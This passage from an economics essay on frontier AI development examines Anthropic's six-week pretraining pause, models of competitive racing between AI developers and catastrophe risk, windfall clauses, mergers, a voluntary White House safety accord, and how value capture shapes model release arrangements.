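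Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened, Nolan reports, so investors did not treat the news as a loss. This does not show that caution is profitable. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace is about $7.8 billion, less than half a percent of the company's first-day valuation. The share price is volatile and can move much further than that for other reasons. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating that weekend, and some investors may also have read the announcement as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

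Delaying pretraining seems to do little to slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because other research and development continues during the delay.

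A second step matters more in the same forecast. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives the estimated effects if the rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
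|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so the agreement between the two forecasts is not independent confirmation. In their analysis, waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate.

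Those forecasts estimate only how much later powerful AI would arrive. The six weeks could be worthwhile even if they didn't delay powerful AI, provided Anthropic uses them well. The company plans to fix security flaws, build restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and clean up its training data. A stolen model could be dangerous as soon as it is stolen, so preventing a theft may matter more than delaying powerful AI by three days.

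It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done without the pause. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably speak out if the company lied about such a public commitment. Records of how Anthropic used its chips before and during the pause could help settle the question.

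### Profit, ownership and belief

Profit is a poor predictor of safety practices among frontier AI developers. The summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. Anthropic and OpenAI were losing money, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and Meta about $62 billion. The grades depend on the institute's judgement and reward companies for publishing information, so they measure safety effort only roughly and don't measure spending. With so few companies, one company with an unusual leader could also hide a real effect of profit.

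Profit from other businesses might not give a developer the kind of stake that encourages spending on AI safety. Alphabet would still own a search engine if it gave up frontier AI, whereas almost everything Anthropic owns depends on its models. A severe enough catastrophe would threaten both companies, but an accident that ended only their AI businesses would destroy a much larger share of Anthropic's value than of Alphabet's. Even so, profit does not easily explain the timing of Anthropic's interest in safety. The company emphasised safety from its founding in 2021, when it had no product to protect, and Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016.

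A company's ownership affects what its leaders can do more than what they want to do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of its board. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters but no right to profits. Shareholders would therefore find it difficult to force the company to resume a delayed training run.

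A structure like this does not guarantee safety spending. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI when the company made its 20 percent pledge, and the team still struggled to get chips. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after nearly all employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, so they had a financial interest in keeping it intact, though they may also have believed in Altman or doubted the board's reasons. Mowshowitz notes that at Anthropic, too, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

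Leaders' beliefs about risk can change the value of safety spending as much as a large difference in profit can. If a measure removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would destroy a company worth $1.75 trillion, a leader who puts that risk at 1 percent would value the measure at $1.75 billion to the company, while one who puts it at 15 percent would value it at about $26 billion. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Amodei presumably cares about that outcome for reasons beyond the share price, which would raise the value he places on safety spending further.

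Anthropic has sometimes given up business for reasons other than preventing accidents. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The prospectus warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company concerned only with near-term profit would probably have accepted the government's terms, although refusing may also have helped Anthropic attract customers and staff.

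In his account of a "Race to the Top", Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. If he is right, safety spending helps recruit scarce researchers and partly pays for itself. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in believing that his company's strategy works.

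Strong beliefs about risk don't always lead to restraint. Amodei, who runs a frontier company, takes the danger seriously but rejects stopping because he thinks that careful developers can make the risks very small and that authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the first belief without arguing for it. Lifland, who also takes the danger seriously, disagrees with that belief. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible and thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, which would require an agreement with China.

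On this evidence, leaders' beliefs explain more of the difference between developers than profit does, and ownership determines how freely leaders can act on those beliefs. Competition still limits how far they go. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, and as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later the company did wait on its own, but only for six weeks, when its rivals were a few months away.

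Anthropic's restraint may also depend on particular people. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. If safety spending then fell while profits kept growing, that would be strong evidence that the founders' beliefs had been responsible for the earlier spending.

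## How the size of the prize affects racing

A bigger prize makes AI developers race harder only if it grows relative to what they would get without winning. In the main models of AI racing, doubling both the winner's profits and everyone else's leaves the race and its risk unchanged. The race can therefore be fast or slow when developers capture a large share of AI's value.

### From patent races to AI

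The economists Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) built early models of companies racing to make the same discovery. Each company chooses once how much to invest, and the models relate the number of competitors to the speed of research (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

Suppose two equally strong companies are competing for a patent worth $100 million. If one of them spends $10 million to double its effort, its chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds, which is worth nearly $17 million. The other company then has the same reason to double its effort, and if it does, each again has a one-half chance. Together they have spent $20 million to get the discovery somewhat earlier. If the patent were worth only $50 million, doubling the effort would gain a company about $8 million, so neither would spend the $10 million.

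A bigger prize speeds up this race because the extra effort costs $10 million whatever the patent is worth. In a race to build powerful AI, much of the downside of hurrying is a higher chance of disaster. A disaster would also destroy the prize, so developers have more to lose from hurrying when the prize is bigger.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled such a race. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, set out the model before adding to it. Each developer has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest score wins:

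score = capability − safety

In the model, the winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. The model's enmity parameter measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.6, a developer that loses to a rival still gets 0.4.

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and everyone knows it. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.5, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.2, and its expected payoff from winning would be 0.2. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. At any higher level of safety, the leader would lose the race. It therefore accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster. In general:

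winner's safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

The race is more dangerous when the lead is smaller or the gap between winning and losing is bigger. More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. When enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent with two developers and 83 percent with five.

The formula contains no dollar amounts, so a $1 trillion prize leads to the same risk as a $1 billion prize if a loser's payoff is the same fraction of the winner's in both cases.

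### When the $1 billion measure also costs time

The safety measure in the earlier example cost $1 billion and cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. A developer that stood to lose more than $100 billion in a disaster would buy it. Now suppose the measure also delays the developer's next model, lowering its chance of winning the prize by 1.5 percentage points, and that the prize is worth as much as the developer would lose in a disaster.

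| Stake and prize, each ($ billion) | Gain from lower risk | Loss from lower chance of winning | Cost of the measure | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | −1.25 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | −1.75 |
| 500 | 5 | 7.5 | 1 | −3.5 |

The measure is not worthwhile at any capture share, because a higher share raises the loss faster than the gain. The gain in the table is slightly too low, since a disaster would also end the developer's chance of winning the prize. If that chance is one in three, the gain rises from 1 percent of the stake to 1.33 percent, which is still too little to make the measure worthwhile.

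High capture does encourage safety when the prize is smaller. If the prize is half the stake, the delay costs 0.75 percent of the stake, and the measure pays off for any developer with more than $400 billion to lose. For the measure to pay off, capture has to be four times as high as it would without a race.

### When a developer stops speeding up

Gan models how far developers would push this trade-off. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research throughout that period. With a higher share, the developer reaches the superhuman AI sooner but leaves less time for safety research to make the later, more dangerous AIs safe.

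Developers race until this condition holds:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- V is the hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every developer took it. Hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens, added up over the whole period.
- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which is the cost of getting the same profits a month later.
- κ is contest sensitivity. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.
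- π is the prize as a share of everything the developers could earn together. If the prize is Π and each developer's stake is B, then π = Π / (Π + NB).

Gan's baseline has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize three times as large as each stake. If each stake is $100 billion, the prize is $300 billion. Each developer has a one-in-three chance of winning, so if there is no catastrophe, it can expect to have $200 billion, which is its stake plus a third of the prize.

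Arriving a month earlier than planned raises a developer's chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points. That is worth $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of the $200 billion. Earlier profits add another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. The extra speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe, but only by a third of V, because only one of the three developers has sped up. The developer therefore keeps speeding up until a third of V reaches 2.75 percent, at which point V is 8.25 percent.

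If all three slowed down together, nobody's odds would change, and a month's delay would cost them only the 0.25 percent. A rule for all three that maximised their joint profit would therefore slow them until V fell to 0.25 percent. When racing, they won't wait unless a month's delay removes 33 times that much hazard.

The table shows what different hurdles (the values of V at which developers stop speeding up) imply in Gan's calibration.

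| Case | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three racing, but arriving early doesn't help to win | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Two racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
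| Three racing | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, then chose κ so that the developers in the model would put half of their computing power into capability research. Because Gan built that speed into the model, its results are not evidence that companies will race this fast. If the inputs were right, we could use the model to calculate how much slower they would go under other arrangements.

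The gap between racing and coordination is much smaller if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because the risk is so low that developers would go faster even without a prize for arriving early.

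### What a higher capture share does

In Gan's model, a developer's payoff is its chance of surviving, times a discount for waiting, times the money it expects:

payoff = survival × discount × (chance of winning × Π + B)

If developers capture twice as much of AI's value, and both Π and B double, every possible choice becomes exactly twice as valuable. The best choice stays the same. In the formula for the hurdle, π doesn't change because the doubling cancels out. Capture of 2 percent and capture of 20 percent lead to the same race. (The protein researchers in Hill and Stein's study faced the same arithmetic until a more important protein attracted another team.)

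The result changes if developers have something to lose besides money. A catastrophe could kill the people who run these companies, and their fear of dying doesn't depend on profits. Suppose half of each developer's stake is non-financial. Halving the share of AI's value that developers capture then halves the prize but lowers the stake by only a quarter, so π falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the hurdle falls from 8.25 to 6.75 percent a month. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

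| Capture share | Stake entirely financial | Half the stake non-financial | Stake entirely non-financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 8.25% | 5.0% | 3.75% |
| Half | 8.25% | 6.75% | 5.75% |
| Baseline | 8.25% | 8.25% | 8.25% |
| Double | 8.25% | 9.3% | 10.75% |

In the middle column, cutting capture to a quarter lowers the hurdle to that of a two-developer race, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. So low capture can make a race safer, because developers have less to win but nearly as much to lose.

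Lower capture can also have the opposite effect. Some leaders may want to be first for power or fame, or to keep the technology from someone they distrust. If half of the prize is non-financial and the stake is entirely financial, halving capture raises the hurdle from 8.25 to 9.75 percent, because developers would still want to win but would have less to lose.

More important than the capture share is how developers come to keep it. Suppose the three developers will make the same total profit in each of these markets:

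| Part of the industry's value that goes only to the winner | Hurdle, percent a month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 | 49% |
| 50% | 8.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 12 | 81% |

Loyal business customers would move the market toward the top row, because a company that arrived late would keep much of its revenue. AI that builds its own successor could move the market toward the bottom row if one developer's lead became permanent.

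It could also raise κ, the value of each month of lead. Doubling κ in Gan's baseline raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, and halving it lowers the chance to 49 percent. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that coming first may bring little advantage. Later entrants can use the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. The race may also have no end, so companies would compete to stay ahead rather than to win once. The fading leads on OpenRouter are consistent with this so far.

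The scaling result applies only to risks that developers take to move faster. A higher capture share still helps them pay for safety measures that have a fixed cost and cause no delay, like the $1 billion measure in its original form. Gan's model also holds the number of developers and their computing power constant when the prize changes, but a higher capture share could increase either.

### When caution doesn't lower the risk

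In Gan's model, a developer that slows down makes everyone a little safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that appears in every competitor's payoff in the same way, so its size doesn't affect when competitors choose to deploy.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent whichever company deploys first. Without a disaster, the winner gains $100 billion and the loser gains $10 billion. With a disaster, each company loses $50 billion. The winner's expected payoff is $70 billion (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50) and the loser's is −$2 billion, a difference of $72 billion. If a disaster cost each company $500 billion, the expected payoffs would fall to −$20 billion for the winner and −$92 billion for the loser. The difference would still be $72 billion, so each company would have just as much reason to race, even though the winner would expect to lose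 money.

This result is bleaker than Gan's, and which is closer to the truth depends on how much one company's caution can reduce the risk. Waiting does little if rivals are close behind and equally careless, but if most of the danger comes from how the leader builds and tests its own model, the leader can prevent some of it by taking more time.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that above a "critical market size", companies may race even when success has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. She and her colleagues think this helps explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on development.

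Companies in this model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding more companies shifts the industry's resources toward speed, which raises the risk. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. UChicago Harris says extra resources improve safety when there are fewer players, so "market size" probably means the number of competing companies.

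A bigger budget can make a company's AI safer or more dangerous, depending on the market it competes in. Suppose a company with $10 billion spends $8 billion on speed and $2 billion on safety, and its budget then doubles. With one rival and a good chance of profiting from AI, it might spend $15 billion on speed and $5 billion on safety. With six rivals, it might expect to lose the race unless it spent $19 billion on speed, which would leave $1 billion for safety.

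High capture could affect racing because profits pay for computing power, even if the balance between prize and stake doesn't change. It would be more likely to help in an industry with a few well-funded developers than in a crowded one. By the same reasoning, limiting computing power could backfire where there are only a few companies.

### Whether companies can hold back without a rule

Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage leads to premature deployment, but that companies may also delay to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. Too few companies then enter the market.

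Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the companies are at risk only when the more capable of them gets ahead of that research. Each company sees its rival's progress and can change speed at any time. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good.

Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the pace of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. The companies earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the hazard of racing is above:

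(1 − g) × (α − β)

Suppose a year of full-speed work by one company raises its own profit by 0.5 log points and lowers its rival's by 0.3. If both race, each gains 0.2 a year. If safety research moves at half their top speed and both slow down to match it, each gains 0.1. Racing therefore earns each company an extra 0.1 a year, and both are better off pacing themselves if racing carries a hazard of more than 10 percent a year.

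At low risk, the two companies race. At high risk, racing cannot last, because a company that is ahead would rather stop and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. That middle range differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes this common comparison and lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom.

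Restraint can hold in this model because a company that breaks away gains almost nothing if its rival sees it and responds at once. Hidden progress weakens that protection, since a company that can work on an AI model for six months before anyone finds out can build a six-month lead. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about the AI models that companies use internally. Bova and colleagues note a contrary result in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where knowing more about who is ahead can increase the risk. Developers in that model choose their safety level once and can't react to their rivals, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that companies can respond to each other seems more realistic for a race that lasts years.

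Multiplying all profits by the same amount would leave Fudenberg and Koh's results unchanged too. The companies in their model also count only their own lost profits in a disaster, and would find it easier to hold back if they cared about anyone else's losses.

### Giving away or capping the prize

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model to see whether it would slow a race.

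In the earlier example, the lead was 0.3 and the enmity was 0.6. Suppose the winner must donate 60 percent of the prize to causes that every developer values at 80 cents per dollar donated.

| | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning, if no disaster | 1 | 0.88 |
| Value of losing, if no disaster | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Chance of disaster | 50% | 0 |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.88 |
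| Loser's expected payoff | 0.2 | 0.64 |

Both developers are better off because the clause narrows the gap between winning and losing. In this example, a pledge of about 56 percent is enough to remove the risk entirely. Developers gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous.

In this model, a windfall clause affects the race only if the donations go to something that the losers value. If every developer considers the donations worthless, the clause reduces the value of winning and the value of losing in the same proportion, and developers race as before. A windfall tax would also have no effect unless the developers cared about what it funded.

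Gan's formula gives a somewhat different result because it gives each developer a stake that the clause doesn't affect. Donating half of the prize to causes nobody in the industry cares about would lower the hurdle from 8.25 to 5.75 percent. Dividing that half equally among the three developers, including the losers, would slow the race more. It would lower the hurdle to 4.5 percent and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, without reducing the industry's total profit.

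The promise may be hard to enforce, because a company that wins this race could become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company gives anything up alone. They also argue that signing costs little in advance, because companies think a windfall is unlikely. That argument is weaker now that investors value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, partly in the hope of such profits.

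In 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025.

A cap on investors' returns affects only very large prizes. Suppose the cap is $200 billion and coming second is worth $100 billion. If winning is worth $1 trillion, the cap reduces what investors gain by winning rather than coming second from $900 billion to $100 billion. If winning is worth $150 billion, the cap has no effect. A cap would therefore weaken the incentive to race mainly where one company might take over the market.

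OpenAI's profit cap had two other weaknesses. It did nothing to reduce the incentives of rivals, which had no such cap. The excess profit would also have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit, which OpenAI's leaders presumably valued far more than their competitors did, so winning would still have been worth much more to them than losing. OpenAI released ChatGPT and grew into one of the largest AI companies while the cap was in place, although nobody knows whether it would have moved faster without the cap.

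### Mergers

In Gan's model, a merger that reduced the number of developers from three to two would lower the hurdle from 8.25 to 5.0 percent a month and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Each developer would have one fewer rival to beat and would bear half of the hazard it adds instead of a third. A single developer would move at the pace of the common rule.

A merger could also make the prize bigger, since a company with one competitor can charge more than a company with two. This alone would not cancel the merger's benefit. Even if the winner took all of the industry's value, the hurdle for two developers would be 8.0 percent, slightly below the baseline hurdle for three. But a month's lead might matter more in a race between two companies, and a somewhat higher κ would make the merger useless. Gan also holds each developer's computing power constant, but merged companies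 would combine theirs and might go faster.

Mergers have costs that these models leave out. Customers would pay more for AI, and fewer people would control it. A monopolist would also consider only its own losses in a catastrophe, so it might still develop AI much faster than the public would want. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only in some circumstances.

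UChicago Harris reports that a competing government project designed for safety rather than speed could lead private companies to be more careful. The project would add another developer to the race, so this effect depends on it staying cautious when it falls behind.

### One company's restraint and common rules

One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every developer. The table gives Gan's results for the case where one of three developers limits its capability research and the other two respond.

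| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if only one holds back | Chance of catastrophe if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even the most extreme restraint by one company achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would, and it is expensive for that company. With stakes of $100 billion and a prize of $300 billion, each developer in the full race has an expected value of about $48 billion, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its chance of winning falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent and its expected value falls to about $38 billion. Each rival's expected value roughly doubles to $100 billion, because the race is safer and has one fewer serious contender.

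In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with the stakes, and speed up if it is small. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two responses. UChicago Harris is more optimistic, reporting that competitors should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to going more carefully. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by six weeks could test this, but the delay is probably too short to produce a visible response. In Gan's baseline, falling a full six weeks behind would reduce the company's chance of winning from 33 to about 31 percent.

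In the same example, a rule that bound all developers would make each worth about $158 billion, more than three times as much as in the race. But each would be tempted to break the rule. By arriving a month early, a developer would gain about 2.75 percent of its expected value and lose less than 0.1 percent to the extra risk.

A voluntary promise to go at the common pace therefore fails in Gan's model but can succeed in Fudenberg and Koh's, where companies watch each other and respond. The difference comes mainly from Gan's assumption that developers choose one speed for the whole period. Real developers can change course, but they can't see everything their rivals are doing, so a promise would be more reliable with some way to check that it's being kept.

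Askell and colleagues argue that companies find it easier to cooperate when they trust each other, all gain from cooperating and lose from a breakdown, lose little by keeping their word if another company doesn't, and gain little by cheating. The developers in Gan's baseline have a lot to gain from cooperation, but they also gain a lot by cheating and lose a lot if they keep their word while another cheats. Inspections would help by giving a cheater less time to build a lead.

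A common rule need not slow AI as much as the 69 months suggest. If developers accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common pace takes 30 months and carries a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the race. Companies that agree on a pace may have trouble with competition law, which is wary of agreements between rivals. Gan thinks the law could treat standards for research and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless. (Gan also finds that immediate publication of every capability finding would slow developers to the coordinated pace.)

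### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, set up an internal team to make sure these controls work, hire an independent auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

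The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also supported rapid data centre expansion and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. More data centres would give developers more resources, which in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of competitors.

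Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because a developer gains as much from arriving early as it did before. The accord could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If every developer raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The developers would also speed up, putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent.

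Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of research produced 25 percent more knowledge and developers kept to their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But developers would respond by going faster, which would raise it to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, this faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

The model may be too pessimistic about audits because it treats safety work and speed as separate choices. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the board could postpone an AI system's release, which would slow development without any rule about speed. How often that happens will depend on how independent the auditors are of the developers, who hire them much as drivers in New York chose the garages that tested their cars.

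Auditors could also provide the transparency that the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's paper need, since they would see models that rivals can't. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find. A developer could pass every audit while building a lead its competitors don't know about, so companies would still have reason to hurry in case a rival was secretly ahead.

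## How value capture shapes the way models are released

A developer whose model is easy to copy can still profit by owning something else that customers need, such as computing power or a popular application. This affects whether the developer sells access to the model, builds products on it, charges for results, publishes the weights or keeps the model to itself. That choice determines who can watch for misuse and whether the developer can withdraw a dangerous model.

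### Who profits when copying is easy

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, Teece explains why inventors so often lose out to imitators. He argues that the outcome depends on how easy an invention is to copy and who owns its complementary assets, meaning the other things a company needs to sell it, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. Coca-Cola can protect its syrup formula, but nobody can stop others from using the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning. When protection is weak, the profit goes to whoever controls a scarce complementary asset.

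Suppose a hospital will pay $300,000 for a scanner and its servicing, which together cost $200,000 to provide. If three companies can build the scanner but only one can service it, the builders undercut each other and the service company keeps most of the $100,000 surplus. If instead one company has an unbreakable patent on the scanner and many can service it, the patent holder keeps most of the surplus.

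Teece argues that EMI failed with the CT scanner because hospitals needed more training and support than it could supply, and because General Electric and Technicare, which already sold medical equipment, could copy the scanner's main features once it was on the market. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. On Teece's account, the company needed a partner with a service network, such as Siemens, and more research would not have saved it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo instead emphasise the cost of EMI's research.

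Teece advises innovators with weak protection to build or buy the scarce assets if they can afford to. Relying on a partner is risky because the partner may learn the technology and become a competitor. Anthropic already faces this risk with its cloud suppliers.

*Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) applied the theory to technologies with many uses, including AI. Pioneers of such technologies can typically extract "only a tiny fraction of the value", because most of the benefits arise in other companies' products. The paper doesn't estimate that fraction.

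AI developers can protect their models through trade secrecy, which EMI could not rely on. Trade secrecy works only if a company can sell a product without revealing how the product works. A model that runs on its developer's own computers largely meets that condition, although rivals can still train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation.

### Five release arrangements

| Arrangement | How the developer earns money | What users and rivals gain | Who can monitor use | Can the developer withdraw it? | What outsiders can inspect |
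|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Subscriptions and usage charges | Users keep most of the value, and rivals can learn from the answers | The developer | Yes | Answers to their own prompts |
| Developer's own applications | Charges for a finished product | Users get a ready-made tool, but rivals see less of the model | The developer, across whole tasks | Yes | The product's behaviour |
| Fees for results | A price per completed job, or a royalty | Users don't pay for failures | The developer and the customer | Yes, if the contract allows it | Mostly the results |
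| Open weights | Hosting, and sales of related products | Anyone can run, adapt or resell the model | Nobody, for private copies | No | The trained parameters |
| Internal use | Faster research and better products | Users benefit only through later products | The developer's own staff | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | Almost nothing without permission |

A developer can combine these arrangements. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its models and also builds applications on them.

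### Selling access and finished products

With paid access, every request passes through computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can ban a customer, add a safeguard or retire a model. Doing so can be expensive. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, Anthropic estimated that cutting off users in China cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

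The developer can also offer different abilities to different customers. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first let only trusted testers use its strongest cybersecurity abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Such limits reduce misuse while keeping most sales. They are less reliable when an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

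A developer that builds its own applications can collect money that would otherwise go to application firms. In the earlier contract-review example, Anthropic would receive $5 for each review instead of 60 cents, but would also have to pay for sales and support. It would see the whole task, which makes misuse easier to recognise, and could restrict the tools the model uses. But if a developer offered its best model only through its own applications, independent researchers would find it harder to test the model outside the situations those applications allow.

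Meta already has the complementary assets for this approach. It wants its Muse models to power an assistant on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). A rival could copy the model much more easily than it could acquire the users of those products.

### Charging for results and discoveries

OpenAI has said it wants its prices to rise with the value of the work its models do. In January 2026, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, predicted that licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing would "share in the value created" (Friar (2026), *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). In July, its chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate IT teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (reported by Chang (2026), *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift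 from token costs to outcomes*).

By August, OpenAI had started letting some major customers pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a customer-support conversation (The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*). OpenAI had not announced the arrangement, and its prices are unknown, but the software company Intercom charges 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolves, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*.

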